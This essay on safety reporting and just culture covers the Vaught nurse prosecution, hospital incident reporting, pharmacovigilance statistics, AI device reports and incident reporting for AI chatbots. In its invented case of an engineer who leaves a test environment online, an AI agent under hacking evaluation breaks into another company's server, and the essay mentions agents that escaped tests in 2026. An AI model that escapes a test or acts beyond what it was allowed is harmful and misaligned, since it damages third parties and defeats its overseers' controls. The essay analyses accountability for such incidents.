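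Dekker proposes a restorative alternative in his later book, *Just Culture*. He asks who was hurt, what they need, and who is obliged to meet those needs, whereas a retributive process focuses on which rule someone broke and what penalty they deserve. His 2008 paper describes an anesthetist who reached for a drug to reverse a patient's paralysis and instead gave more of the drug that causes it. The two vials lay side by side with the same yellow labels and caps. The patient was unharmed, and colleagues turned out to have made the same mistake without ever raising it. For Dekker, holding people accountable here means getting them to tell the story and making somebody responsible for separating the vials.

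The evidence for this approach is still mostly about the process rather than whether it reduces harm to patients. In a 2022 paper, Turner, Dekker and colleagues reported that it involved more of the people affected, improved the experience of the staff concerned and led to better recommendations.

The main reply is that organizations have to draw a line somewhere. Robert Wachter, the physician who interviewed Marx, told Dekker in another PSNet interview that just culture had always seemed to him a practical attempt to balance fixing systems with the need to mark some behavior as unacceptable. If a surgeon keeps skipping safety checks, the hospital has to choose between intervening and letting that surgeon keep operating. Marx knew of no organization, even among those that called themselves "blame-free," that would not discipline someone for recklessness.

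Dekker advises organizations to settle in advance who will decide whether an error is punished, to involve the person's peers, and to keep the person's direct manager from being the first to handle the case. Airline review committees, which include union members, follow some of this advice, and a later EU regulation writes just culture into law. An organization could go further by having peers apply the substitution test before they learn how the event ended.

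### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, went to get the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that she typed "VE" into a computerized drug cabinet, but the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. She then used an override that unlocked many more drugs, typed "VE" again and took out vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles. Murphey died after the injection.

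Prosecutors called the override reckless, but that is hard to sustain under Reason's third question. Vaught testified that nurses used overrides every day, and a former Vanderbilt nurse who testified for the prosecution said that all the nurses were facing delays at the cabinets and could use overrides to get around them. Marx would probably call the override at-risk behavior at most.

Failing to check the drug is a separate act and harder to excuse. Vaught read the vial for mixing instructions but missed both the drug's name and a warning on the cap that it was a paralyzing agent, according to ICD10monitor's *Experts Pile on the Case of Convicted Nurse*. Vaught described becoming "complacent" and "distracted" to the nursing board. KFF Health News reported that nurses protesting against the prosecution often said "It could have been me", which is the substitution test in other words. But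 a defendant's supporters are not a neutral panel of peers, and some may have been thinking of the override rather than the warnings. Reason's questions probably lead to "possible negligent error", which falls in the gray area.

The jury took a similar view in March 2022, acquitting Vaught of reckless homicide, the most serious charge, but convicting her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge gave her three years' probation, after which the conviction could be expunged, according to OPB's *Tennessee nurse convicted in lethal drug error sentenced to three years probation* (2022). People disagree about whether negligence deserves punishment at all. Marx's primer quotes the argument that the threat of punishment cannot deter people who don't realize they are taking a risk, and the counterargument that it gives them a reason to pay more attention.

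Dekker's objection fits the rest of the case well. *Former TN nurse sentenced for fatal dosing error seeks license return* (Farmer, 2023) describes a 2018 letter in which Tennessee's health department first decided that Vaught's errors "did not merit further action". The department later reopened the case, and the nursing board revoked her license. In 2025 the Tennessee Court of Appeals upheld the revocation in *Radonda Vaught v. Tennessee Board of Nursing* and ruled that Vaught had waited too long to argue that the first decision barred the second.

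The hospital had fired Vaught, failed to report the error to regulators, though the law required it, and told the medical examiner that Murphey died of natural causes. The state learned of the error from an anonymous tip. An investigator testified that the health department thought the hospital bore a "heavy burden of responsibility", yet the hospital received no penalty. Even if the hospital had followed Reason's scheme perfectly, it could not have bound the prosecutors, who played the jury a recording of Vaught admitting the error to law enforcement.

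### An engineer leaves the connection open

In an invented case, an engineer at an AI company is setting up a test of an agent's hacking skills, due on Friday. The written procedure requires disconnecting the test environment from the internet, but the test software needs files from outside, and building an offline copy would take two days. The engineer leaves the connection open. Managers had accepted the same shortcut before two earlier releases. During the test, the agent breaks into another company's server, and the engineer reports it the next morning.

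The engineer meant to leave the connection open but did not mean the agent to use it, so this was not sabotage, and no drugs were involved. The engineer did knowingly break a procedure that was available, clear and correct. Whether the procedure was also workable depends on whether the investigator treats the Friday deadline as fixed. If managers alone could move it, the procedure was unworkable for the engineer, and this was largely a system-induced violation. The substitution test supports the same conclusion, because colleagues had taken the same shortcut with approval. The panel would need to consider training only if it thought a careful peer would have refused. Marx's scheme would call for coaching and a change to the schedule.

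The answer would change if the engineer had known that this agent had already tried to escape from a test, and had told the managers that the connection was closed. That would be conscious disregard of a serious risk, plus a lie. Marx would judge the engineer the same way if the agent had never used the connection, but then nobody else might ever have learned of the shortcut, and the company would depend on the engineer's willingness to report it.

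**The managers** also chose the shortcut without wanting the break-in. They can call the procedure unworkable only if someone above them set the date, because if they could have moved it, they created the problem themselves. Other managers at the company might well have done the same, but that may only show how widespread the habit was. A lack of training could excuse a manager whom nobody had told about the risk, though this became harder to claim after agents broke out of several companies' tests in 2026. A manager who knew about those cases and still approved an open connection to save two days comes close to recklessness.

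**The company** does not fit the questions well because it has no state of mind apart from what its people knew and decided. An investigator would have to look at who set the date, what warnings they had and what they gave up to meet it. The procedure was workable for the company, which could have delayed the test or paid for an offline copy months earlier. Poor training does not excuse the company either, since it provides the training.

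The substitution test is the most misleading of these questions. If every AI developer is racing to release models, a comparable company would probably have made the same choice, and the test would excuse them all. The test works for a nurse or an engineer because someone else set their working conditions, and if they are found blameless, responsibility moves to whoever did. A company that sets its own deadline has no one above it to take that responsibility.

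The company could argue that it did not choose the competition and that waiting would hand the market to less careful rivals. This constraint is real, but it better justifies a rule that binds every developer than leniency for the one whose agent broke into a server. The case for leniency toward honest error also rests partly on the idea that punishment can't deter accidents, but a company sets its release schedule deliberately, and the prospect of a fine could change it.

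A rule made for individuals therefore can't excuse a company that chose the pressure its engineer worked under. The company also should not be the only judge of that engineer because, as Reason observed, blaming the people closest to an accident deflects blame from the organization. A regulator might still offer the company a lighter penalty for reporting the break-in early, but it would have to justify that leniency by the value of the information it received in return.

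## Patient safety reporting in hospitals and its limited record of learning

When Vanderbilt failed to report Charlene Murphey's death in 2017, American hospitals had already spent almost two decades building systems for reporting such errors. The effort began with *To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body. It estimated that medical errors caused up to 98,000 deaths a year and argued that hospitals could fix safety problems only if staff reported the ones they saw. Britain's health department published a similar report in 2000. According to the history *The Moment of Patient Safety*, the two reports made aviation the model for hospitals, which borrowed its checklists, simulator training and confidential reporting.

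British reformers wanted news of a safety problem found in one hospital to reach others as quickly as it would in aviation. They illustrated this with the example of an "orange wire". If a mechanic finds a defective orange wire in one aircraft, airlines everywhere can check the same wire in every aircraft of that type.

### Three versions of the aviation model

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs its own hospitals, made the closest copy of NASA's aviation reporting system. It paid NASA to run a Patient Safety Reporting System (PSRS) for VA staff, and the system opened nationwide in 2002. According to NASA's *What is the PSRS?*, the agency handles a nurse's report much as it handles a pilot's, including mailing back the strip that identifies the reporter, and sends out a bulletin if the hazard is serious.

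The VA also has an internal system. A safety manager at each hospital scores reported events by severity and probability, and a high score leads to a root cause analysis, a structured investigation of why the event happened. Staff had completed more than 10,000 of these analyses by 2009, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration's National Patient Safety Program* (2009). The VA increasingly favored its own system over NASA's. Between 2002 and 2008, NASA's yearly budget for handling the hospital reports fell from $3 million to $1.4 million, while the budget of the VA's safety office rose from $3.6 million to $10 million. NASA's *Patient Safety Reporting System* still offers the service to any hospital.

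England and Wales built a much larger system, the National Reporting and Learning System. It opened in 2003 and collected more than 5.5 million voluntary reports between 2005 and 2009, according to *Mortality as an indicator of patient safety in orthopaedics*. Most reports came through hospitals' own reporting systems. NHS England has since replaced the national system with the Learn from Patient Safety Events service.

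Other American hospitals can send reports to patient safety organizations under a 2005 law. These organizations are private firms or public bodies that analyze reports for the hospitals that sign up with them. Regulators and health insurers cannot serve in this role. The law gives the material an evidentiary privilege, which keeps it out of most lawsuits. HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US health department, counted 108 of these organizations in *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025). The 44 that said they worked with hospitals served a median of 47 each.

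Congress also wanted a national database to combine their reports, but only 3 of those 44 organizations contributed to it in 2022. The database received 200,110 reports that year, while one organization told HHS OIG that it alone collects 500,000. Contributing is voluntary, many organizations don't use the required format, and contributors get little useful analysis in return.

Hospitals also fear that the health department will use the reports to punish them, even though a contractor removes identifying details before the department sees anything. Pilots distrusted the FAA's program in 1975 for a similar reason, despite its formal promise of confidentiality.

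### How much harm the systems miss

To measure what staff fail to report, researchers need another way of finding harm. In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) reviewed the records of 795 adults admitted to three large American hospitals in October 2004. Trained reviewers searched each record for "triggers", such as an abnormal lab result or a dose of an antidote, and investigated any they found to see whether care had harmed the patient. A physician checked their conclusions.

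The record review found 354 adverse events, an automated screen of discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found 4. The study's total of 393 is the sum of these, so either no two methods found the same event or the study counted some events more than once. In either case, staff had reported about 1% of the adverse events, even though the researchers had chosen the hospitals for their well-established safety programs. The record review found four deaths, none of which appeared in the voluntary reports, according to a breakdown in American Medical News (2011).

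The reviewers did not assess whether the harm was preventable, so some of the unreported events probably involved no mistake. Classen and colleagues found adverse events in 33% of admissions. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* cites a study of 11 Massachusetts hospitals that found preventable adverse events in 7%. The hospitals and methods differ, but the gap suggests that much of the unreported harm would not have looked like an error to ward staff.

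HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) supports this explanation. Physicians reviewed the records of 780 randomly selected Medicare patients, most of whom would be 65 or older, who left the hospital in October 2008, and identified 302 harmful events. The inspectors then asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems had captured each event. Hospitals answered for 293 events and had captured 40 of them, or about 14%. They had captured only 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The true share captured could be higher, because the inspectors asked two years later and some hospitals may have lost records or withheld them for fear of lawsuits.

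Hospital administrators thought staff had not considered 62% of all the events reportable, often because there was no obvious error or the harm was a known side effect. Staff had reported every fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters. The administrators were guessing at the staff's reasons, but if they were right, protecting staff from punishment would not have brought in most of the missing reports.

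A newer study, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, looked at Medicare patients who left the hospital in October 2018. Hospitals gave information on 266 harmful events. They had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The inspectors could not classify the rest.

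The rise from 14% to 35% may reflect hospitals getting better at finding harm without relying on reports, rather than staff becoming more willing to report. Record reviews flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. The share of Medicare patients who suffered harm barely changed, from 27% in 2008 to 25% in 2018.

A low capture rate is a more serious flaw in a system that counts harm than in one that looks for causes. The hospitals' response to the events they captured is more worrying. In the 2012 study, they investigated 28 of 40 events and changed a policy or practice after 5. They skipped the other 12 investigations because they suspected the events were isolated, which is hard to know without investigating. In the newer study, hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48 events that inspectors had enough information to follow up, and had made improvements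 after 11.

### Too many reports, too little investigation

Carl Macrae, a psychologist who studies safety in aviation and health care, thinks hospitals copied the wrong part of aviation's approach to safety. In *The problem with incident reporting*, Macrae (2015) writes that "we collect too much and do too little". Airlines already had decades of experience investigating accidents when they set up incident reporting. Hospitals had no such history and built databases instead. Macrae argues that health care "simply reproduced the filing cabinets" described in Britain's 2000 report, which had warned about this problem, noting that British Airways had 47 cabinets full of old investigations that nobody could search for trends.

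Patient falls, for example, made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in one count of reports to the English system. After the first few thousand reports, another report of an ordinary fall adds little information. Macrae would count falls in some other way and reserve incident reporting for serious or surprising events. If staff keep reporting the same problem, they are reporting well, but their hospital is learning little from what they report.

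Hospitals and their overseers also use the number of reports to measure performance. Some treat a rising number as a sign of a healthy culture and others as a sign of danger, and either interpretation gives managers a reason to manipulate the figures. Amy Edmondson's study of nursing units had already shown why such counts mislead.

Interviews and surveys add several more reasons why reports lead to so little:

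- **Staff hear nothing back.** Macrae cites evidence that many systems give the people who report very little feedback.
- **Staff fix the problem and move on.** In interviews by Hewitt, Chreim and colleagues for *Fix and forget or fix and report* (2015), health care workers generally gave reporting low priority once they had dealt with a problem, so other wards may never hear of it.
- **Doctors seldom report.** Nurses filed 31 of the 40 reports in the 2012 federal study. Stewart, Harrison and Lawton (2013), in *Most doctors have negative experiences of reporting incidents*, suggest that doctors may fear punishment or doubt that a report will help. Their silence may be one reason why hospitals were more likely to miss harm from surgery and other procedures in the newer study.

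Staff at American hospitals spend an estimated 40 million hours a year writing and handling 30 million reports, at a cost of $2.4 billion, according to an essay on the Society of Hospital Medicine's blog. That is about $80 per report, compared with roughly $24 at NASA's aviation reporting system, although NASA's figure leaves out the time pilots spend writing reports.

Even a good investigation can fail to remove a hazard. The VA's safety office found weaknesses in how hospitals labeled blood and laboratory specimens, which can lead to the kind of mix-up in David Marx's example of the dimmed lights. In 2004 the VA funded a project to give staff handheld bar code scanners, and pilot tests began at 16 facilities in 2007. The department then reorganized its computer staff, and by 2009 progress had "virtually stopped", according to the VA Office of Inspector General. As a result, patients did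 not get the full benefit of the project.

### How hospitals differ from aviation

| Condition | Aviation | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives a report | NASA, or an airline committee that includes the union | Often the reporter's own manager |
| Protection from penalties | The FAA waives fines and suspensions under set conditions | Licensing boards offer no comparable general waiver |
| What fills the database | A wide range of hazards, from which NASA selects some for full analysis | Large numbers of common events, such as falls |
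| Who investigates | Airline safety teams, and independent national bodies for accidents | Usually the hospital itself |
| How far a fix can spread | To every aircraft of the same type | Often one hospital at a time, because equipment and procedures differ |
| How common harm is | Rare on airline flights | About a quarter of hospitalized Medicare patients |

The VA gave its staff an outside body to report to, much like the one pilots have, but still relied mainly on its internal system. An independent body can make people more willing to report, but it can't standardize hospitals' equipment or make their managers act. Hospitals also have more harm to investigate. An airline can investigate every serious event in depth, while a large hospital would have to choose among hundreds.

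Macrae's contrast makes aviation look slightly better than it is, since NASA also issues alerts about only a small share of the reports it collects and can't order anyone to fix a hazard. But aviation has strong institutions outside NASA that can take up a problem, including accident investigators, manufacturers and airline safety departments. England has moved in this direction by creating an independent national patient safety investigator, which started work in 2017.

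### What reporting has found

Supporters of hospital reporting accept many of these criticisms but think better analysis could get much more from the reports. One research group had analyzed more than 50,000 written reports from British primary care, and its reply to Macrae, *Opportunities for incident reporting*, described a method for drawing lessons from them. The group agreed that simply asking for more reports would not solve the problem. Macrae conceded that such analysis can produce valuable insights, but maintained that collecting data still distracted hospitals from working together to investigate and fix problems.

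In 2008 the agency that ran the English system issued an alert about hydrogen peroxide in the water used for hemodialysis, in which a machine cleans a patient's blood. Hospitals can use the chemical to disinfect their pipes, but traces that are harmless in drinking water can destroy red blood cells if they pass through a dialysis machine into the blood. The doctors who see a patient's anemia and the engineers who treat the water may know nothing about each other's work. Macrae cites the alert as a strong example of learning and improvement after a serious incident.

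This hazard was unusually well suited to a national reporting system because, like the orange wire, it had a specific cause that other hospitals could look for and remove. Falls and bedsores have many causes, which vary from ward to ward, so a national alert is less useful for preventing them.

In a 2019 survey by the inspector general, nearly all hospitals that worked with a patient safety organization found the relationship valuable. Administrators in the 2012 study also said that staff reports explained the circumstances of an event better than other methods did. These opinions don't show that patients suffered less harm.

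Supporters also hope AI can help with the backlog. HHS OIG suggests using it to find safety events in written narratives and convert them to the national database's format.

Investigating failures of clinical software calls for different skills, and the VA's work on electronic health records is a precedent. *Teamwork and Patient Safety in Intensive Care Units* describes a VA office that takes voluntary reports of safety problems with the records software. An analyst studies the system's logs, consults specialists in how people use technology, and tries to reproduce the fault by recreating the circumstances. A hospital could investigate a clinical AI tool's bad recommendation in much the same way if it had kept the inputs and could still run the same version of the model.

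## Drug and medical device reporting: finding harm in incomplete data

A patient's skin can blister even after a nurse gives the right drug at the right dose. There is no mistake for a report to reveal, and neither the nurse nor the hospital can tell from one case whether the drug caused the blistering. Regulators therefore collect reports from across a country and look for harms reported unusually often with a particular product. For drugs, this is called pharmacovigilance.

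Anyone may report a problem to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, but manufacturers must. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules for devices. A manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries, and any malfunction that would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. The manufacturer normally has 30 days to report, or 5 if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

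The FDA's privacy rules are almost the reverse of those in aviation. Aviation groups insisted on keeping airline names and aircraft models out of NASA's database. The FDA removes the patient's identity but publishes the name of the product, because people can't act on a warning without knowing which drug it concerns.

### From thalidomide to the FDA's databases

Doctors in many countries prescribed thalidomide for morning sickness in the late 1950s. It caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies before its makers withdrew it, mostly from late 1961. A doctor who delivered one such baby had no routine way to learn of the others. Britain responded in 1964 with the Yellow Card scheme, named after the cards doctors used for their reports. The Netherlands and Denmark were also among the first countries to set up such systems, and the World Health Organization started an international program,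 according to *Pharmacists’ Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*.

The FDA later built separate databases for different products, including FAERS for drugs and MAUDE for devices. Together they received about 6 million reports a year. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. It planned to move device reports there by the end of May, but in July The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still described MAUDE as receiving monthly updates. The new system also charts data and compares products. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's note to companies, warns that this will make the data easier to search but also easier to misread.

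### Finding a signal in a two-by-two table

Suppose a regulator has 200 reports about one drug, and 20 of them mention liver injury. It also has 10,000 reports about all other drugs, of which 100 mention liver injury.

| | Mention liver injury | Do not mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This drug | a = 20 | b = 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | c = 100 | d = 9,900 | 10,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the share of reports that mention the event in each row:

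PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (20/200) / (100/10,000) = 10

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares the odds instead:

ROR = ad/bc = (20 × 9,900) / (180 × 100) = 11

The two are close when the event makes up a small share of reports. Both would be about 1 if the drug had no connection with liver injury and people reported all drugs in the same way. In that case the drug's 200 reports would include two or three liver injuries, not 20.

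A handful of reports can produce a high ratio by chance, so analysts also set thresholds. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes a common rule that requires at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. The interval in this example runs from about 6 to 16, so the drug easily passes. Analysts call the result a "signal of disproportionate reporting", which is only a reason to look further. They next check whether the drug's official information already lists the reaction. Clinicians then read the individual reports, looking at when the injury began, the patient's medical history and anything else that might explain it.

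The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) tested this rule on old reports. Between 2003 and 2007, regulators had added 405 medically important reactions to the official information for the drugs in the study. The rule flagged 217 of these (54%) an average of 2.45 years before the regulators' usual methods did. It flagged 79 later and missed 109 during the study period. It produced 1,561 flags that needed further evaluation, or about seven for each reaction caught early.

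That is good evidence that the method can find real hazards sooner. It does not show that patients would have avoided harm, because regulators would still have had to investigate each flag and doctors would have had to change what they prescribed. The EMA concluded that the method should supplement established ones, not replace them.

### How news coverage can nearly double the ratio

Suppose a newspaper runs a story about liver injuries in people taking this drug, and 20 more patients report genuine liver injuries that happened before the story appeared. The drug now has 40 liver reports out of 220, so the PRR rises from 10 to about 18 and the ROR from 11 to 22, even though the drug is no more dangerous than before.

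Specialists call this notoriety bias, and it matters most when the publicity concerns one particular harm. If the story had instead doubled the drug's reports of every kind, 40 of 400 would have mentioned liver injury and the PRR would still be 10. Analysts can also check whether the ratio rose before or after the coverage. Cutroneo and colleagues note that recent studies have found the bias less important for signal detection than people once thought.

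**Duplicates** can also inflate the ratio. If the patient's doctor and the manufacturer both reported each injury, the original 20 reports describe only ten cases. Removing the duplicates would cut the PRR from 10 to 5.3. Analysts have no perfect method for finding duplicates, because two reports of one case may give different dates or leave out the patient's age.

A well-known problem with one drug can also hide the same problem in another. Suppose the comparison group also includes 900 reports of liver injury from an older drug known to cause it. The PRR for the first drug then falls to 1.1, and the signal disappears. Analysts who suspect this can exclude the older drug and recalculate the ratio.

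### Missing reports and missing patients

Most adverse drug reactions are never reported. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?*. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* gives the review's interquartile range as 82% to 98%, and a median of 85% in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs. Even for toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, people in Canada reported only 4% of 674 episodes, as *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* notes.

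The ratios can still be useful when this many reports are missing. If people failed to report 94% of cases for every drug and every reaction, each cell of the table would shrink by the same proportion and the PRR would stay the same on average, although a signal would take longer to appear. Uneven reporting does more damage, for example when doctors report reactions to new drugs but stop reporting reactions to old ones.

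The table also leaves out everyone who took the drug without a reported problem. The 20 liver injuries might have occurred among 2,000 patients or 2 million, and the ratio would be 10 in either case. The ratio therefore can't show how likely a patient is to be harmed, or which of two drugs is safer. A drug that doubled the rate of every kind of harm could have a PRR of 1 for each, because each harm's share of the drug's reports would not change.

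Finally, a real association may have another cause. People with diabetes have a higher risk of pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, so there may be many reports of it among users of a diabetes drug that doesn't cause it. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 100 published analyses, many of which overstated the causal link or based clinical advice on the ratios alone. Reporting is much better suited to detecting rare, distinctive harms that are usually caused by drugs. Thalidomide's limb defects stood out because they were otherwise so uncommon. A drug that slightly raised the risk of heart attacks would be much harder to detect this way, since many of its users would have had one anyway.

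### The device reports that doctors could not see

After a surgical stapler locked up during an operation to remove an appendix, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE for similar failures and found nothing. But when he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

In March 2019, KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* revealed that the FDA had allowed some manufacturers to send it periodic spreadsheets of injuries and malfunctions instead of individual public reports. These spreadsheets were called alternative summary reports. In 2016, the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the hidden database, so outsiders could see less than 1% of the total.

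The program began as a way to save staff time. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official, recalled that about 15 staff members had to review thousands of reports a month, many so alike that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing". A spreadsheet let them look quickly for new problems or sudden increases. Kessler said the FDA originally published the list of exempt devices, and that he didn't know why it had stopped. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, said he had never heard of the program.

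The FDA ended the program that June and released the data. Jeff Shuren, who ran the agency's device center, defended the program's purpose in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, saying that it had covered well-known risks and let reviewers concentrate on new ones. That is a reasonable way to use 15 people's time, but it doesn't explain why the totals had to be kept from the public. A surgeon who already knows that staplers can misfire still needs to know whether one model misfires more often than another.

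The released files held 5.7 million incidents, according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA’s Hidden Device Database*. They included 176 deaths, although the program excluded deaths except for some involving heart valves. Blood glucose meters accounted for 2.4 million incidents, a less alarming number given how many people with diabetes use a meter several times a day.

The exemptions also distorted trends. Medtronic, which owns a leading stapler maker, publicly reported 1,000 malfunctions or injuries involving surgical staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after its exemption had ended. Much of this elevenfold increase could be due to reports becoming public again.

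NASA's confidentiality protects the person who reports, whereas the FDA's exemptions hid the scale of the hazard from the doctors choosing the device. A newer program still lets makers of more than 5,600 types of device summarize malfunctions, but the summaries are public and cannot include deaths or serious injuries. Counting entries can still understate the number of events, because a single entry may represent 156 of them.

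### What device reports reveal about AI

Medical devices that use AI already fall under these rules, so their record is a partial test of how well this kind of reporting suits AI. Babic and colleagues linked 823 such devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of reports, but in their breakdown the four most reported product types account for about 82%. By either figure, hundreds of devices have few reports or none, and the database doesn't show whether those devices are safe, little used or poorly monitored. The two products with the most reports may simply have makers who are more diligent about reporting.

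The reports often lacked the detail needed for an investigation. None gave the location of the event, and 73% did not say whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on devices in general. The missing locations are a particular problem for AI because a model that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients.

Reading the narratives also changed the meaning of some entries. The data included the deaths of two people who used the glucose monitor, but neither report gave a reason to blame the device. The maker of heart-scan software reported an injury after the software appeared to have missed a patient's disease, but later traced the error to a human analyst. A system for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the right people.

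Babic and colleagues' most important criticism is that some AI failures don't show up in any single case. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. Nothing has necessarily gone wrong, since there was a 20% chance that the patient was healthy. But if the device gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated. A doctor who sees one of those patients has no malfunction to report, because finding the fault requires comparing many predictions with what happened.

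The same is true when a device's performance declines because the patients change, or when it does worse for one racial group. Babic and colleagues therefore suggest that manufacturers provide quarterly updates on changes to training data and conditions of use, along with checks of the device's performance. These would supplement reports of individual harm, which remain useful for failures such as an alert that never arrives.

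Researchers also struggle to find the AI cases. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* found that device naming systems lacked codes for AI, so its researchers had to screen records by hand. An international coding scheme described in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* has 27 main categories of device problem, one of which covers both ordinary software and AI systems.

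### California's case for reporting AI harms

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argued in June 2025 for applying this kind of reporting to general-purpose AI. Its central argument resembles the case for the Yellow Card scheme. Regulators can't list every way a new product might hurt people, but they can ask for reports of harm to life, property or finances and use them to learn the causes. Different companies' models may share a weakness, so a report about one could help protect users of another. The California report also expected agencies to deal with many of the problems under their existing powers.

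It proposed making reports mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, starting with a narrow set of harms and widening it later. Starting narrow would spare reviewers the mass of trivial reports that overwhelmed Kessler's staff. But it could also exclude the unexpected harms that reporting is meant to find. One solution would be to keep the developers' legal duty narrow and let users report anything, much as patients can tell the FDA about any suspected reaction. Later that year, California passed a law requiring large developers to report certain safety incidents.

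The report suggests considering an exemption from some mandatory reporting for developers who test a model sufficiently before release and publish a summary of the results. This suggestion is harder to defend. Drug companies run large trials before approval and still have to report reactions afterwards, because trials miss rare harms and harms to patients unlike those who took part. Exempting well-tested models would remove reports of the problems that testing missed.

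The report also describes the system as comparatively cheap, since agencies would mostly wait for reports to arrive. But it acknowledges that investigating them can be expensive, citing an estimate of billions of dollars over ten years for a mandatory US cyber incident reporting program. An AI agency that budgeted only for collecting reports would soon face the same choice the FDA did, between reading every report and setting some aside.

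### What to count when a chatbot changes

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of the painkiller acetaminophen is safe to take. The chatbot gives a dose that is too high, and the person takes it and is hospitalized with liver damage. To enter this case in a two-by-two table, a regulator would have to decide what the product was, who had been exposed to it and what counted as the event.

**The product** could be the chatbot's brand, the underlying model, or the exact version with its instructions and tools on that day. The choice can determine whether a fault is found. In a hypothetical year, a chatbot receives 5,200 reports, 200 of them during the two weeks a faulty update is in place. Of those 200 reports, 20 mention a dosing error, compared with 50 of the 5,000 from the rest of the year. Other chatbots have 100 such reports out of 10,000. The PRR is 10 for the faulty version alone but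 1.3 for the brand over the whole year. The confidence interval for the brand extends just below 1, so the usual rule would not flag it.

If reports are split by version, a version that lasts two days may never collect three reports. A regulator could group versions that share a model and separately watch for sudden changes after an update. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) recommends something similar for drugs, where a sudden rise in reports may point to a manufacturing fault or a new kind of use. Either method requires knowing which version the person used. Medical devices carry a unique code for this purpose, but a chatbot user is unlikely to know the version, so the company would have to attach it to the report automatically.

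The measure of exposure should depend on the harm. For a dosing error, the useful denominator is the number of people who asked that version of the model about doses. For emotional dependence, it might be hours of use over several months, during which the company may have replaced the model several times. A company that runs its own chatbot could estimate these figures from its logs, which would give regulators a denominator that drug reports lack. The California report suggests collecting counts of users, queries and downloads from the services that distribute models. Those counts would still miss much of the use of models that people download and run on their own computers.

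The event in this case is the liver damage, and the wrong answer is the malfunction that may have led to it. If the patient had noticed the error and taken the normal dose, it would have been a near miss. A form should have separate fields for the answer and the outcome, since a wrong answer often does no harm and a patient can come to harm after a correct one. It should also have a field for whether the patient used AI. Otherwise a doctor may report the liver damage as a reaction to acetaminophen, and the data won't show that a chatbot was involved.

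Someone would then have to investigate the cause. If the company has kept the conversation and the model version, it can ask the model the same question hundreds of times and count how often it gives the dangerous answer. A drug maker can't rerun a patient's case this way. Repeating the question would show whether the chatbot tends to give bad advice, but not whether this person would have taken too much anyway. It is also hard to establish the cause when people who confide in a chatbot report suicidal thoughts. Some will have turned to it because they were already in distress, just as people who take a diabetes drug already had a higher risk of pancreatitis.

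## Peer review and shared reporting in nuclear power, rail and shipping

American nuclear operators send reports to a government agency, as drug and device makers do. Since 1979 they have also inspected one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a body they own.

US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that March. A relief valve stuck open, operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The crew there also cut back the water, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the problem in about 20 minutes. No clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island, just as United's warning never reached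 TWA.

### Why competitors police one another

In *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees draws on more than a hundred interviews to trace how the nuclear industry changed after the Three Mile Island accident. The title reflects his explanation that an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public and the government against every other plant, so even a careful company had a reason to worry about a careless one.

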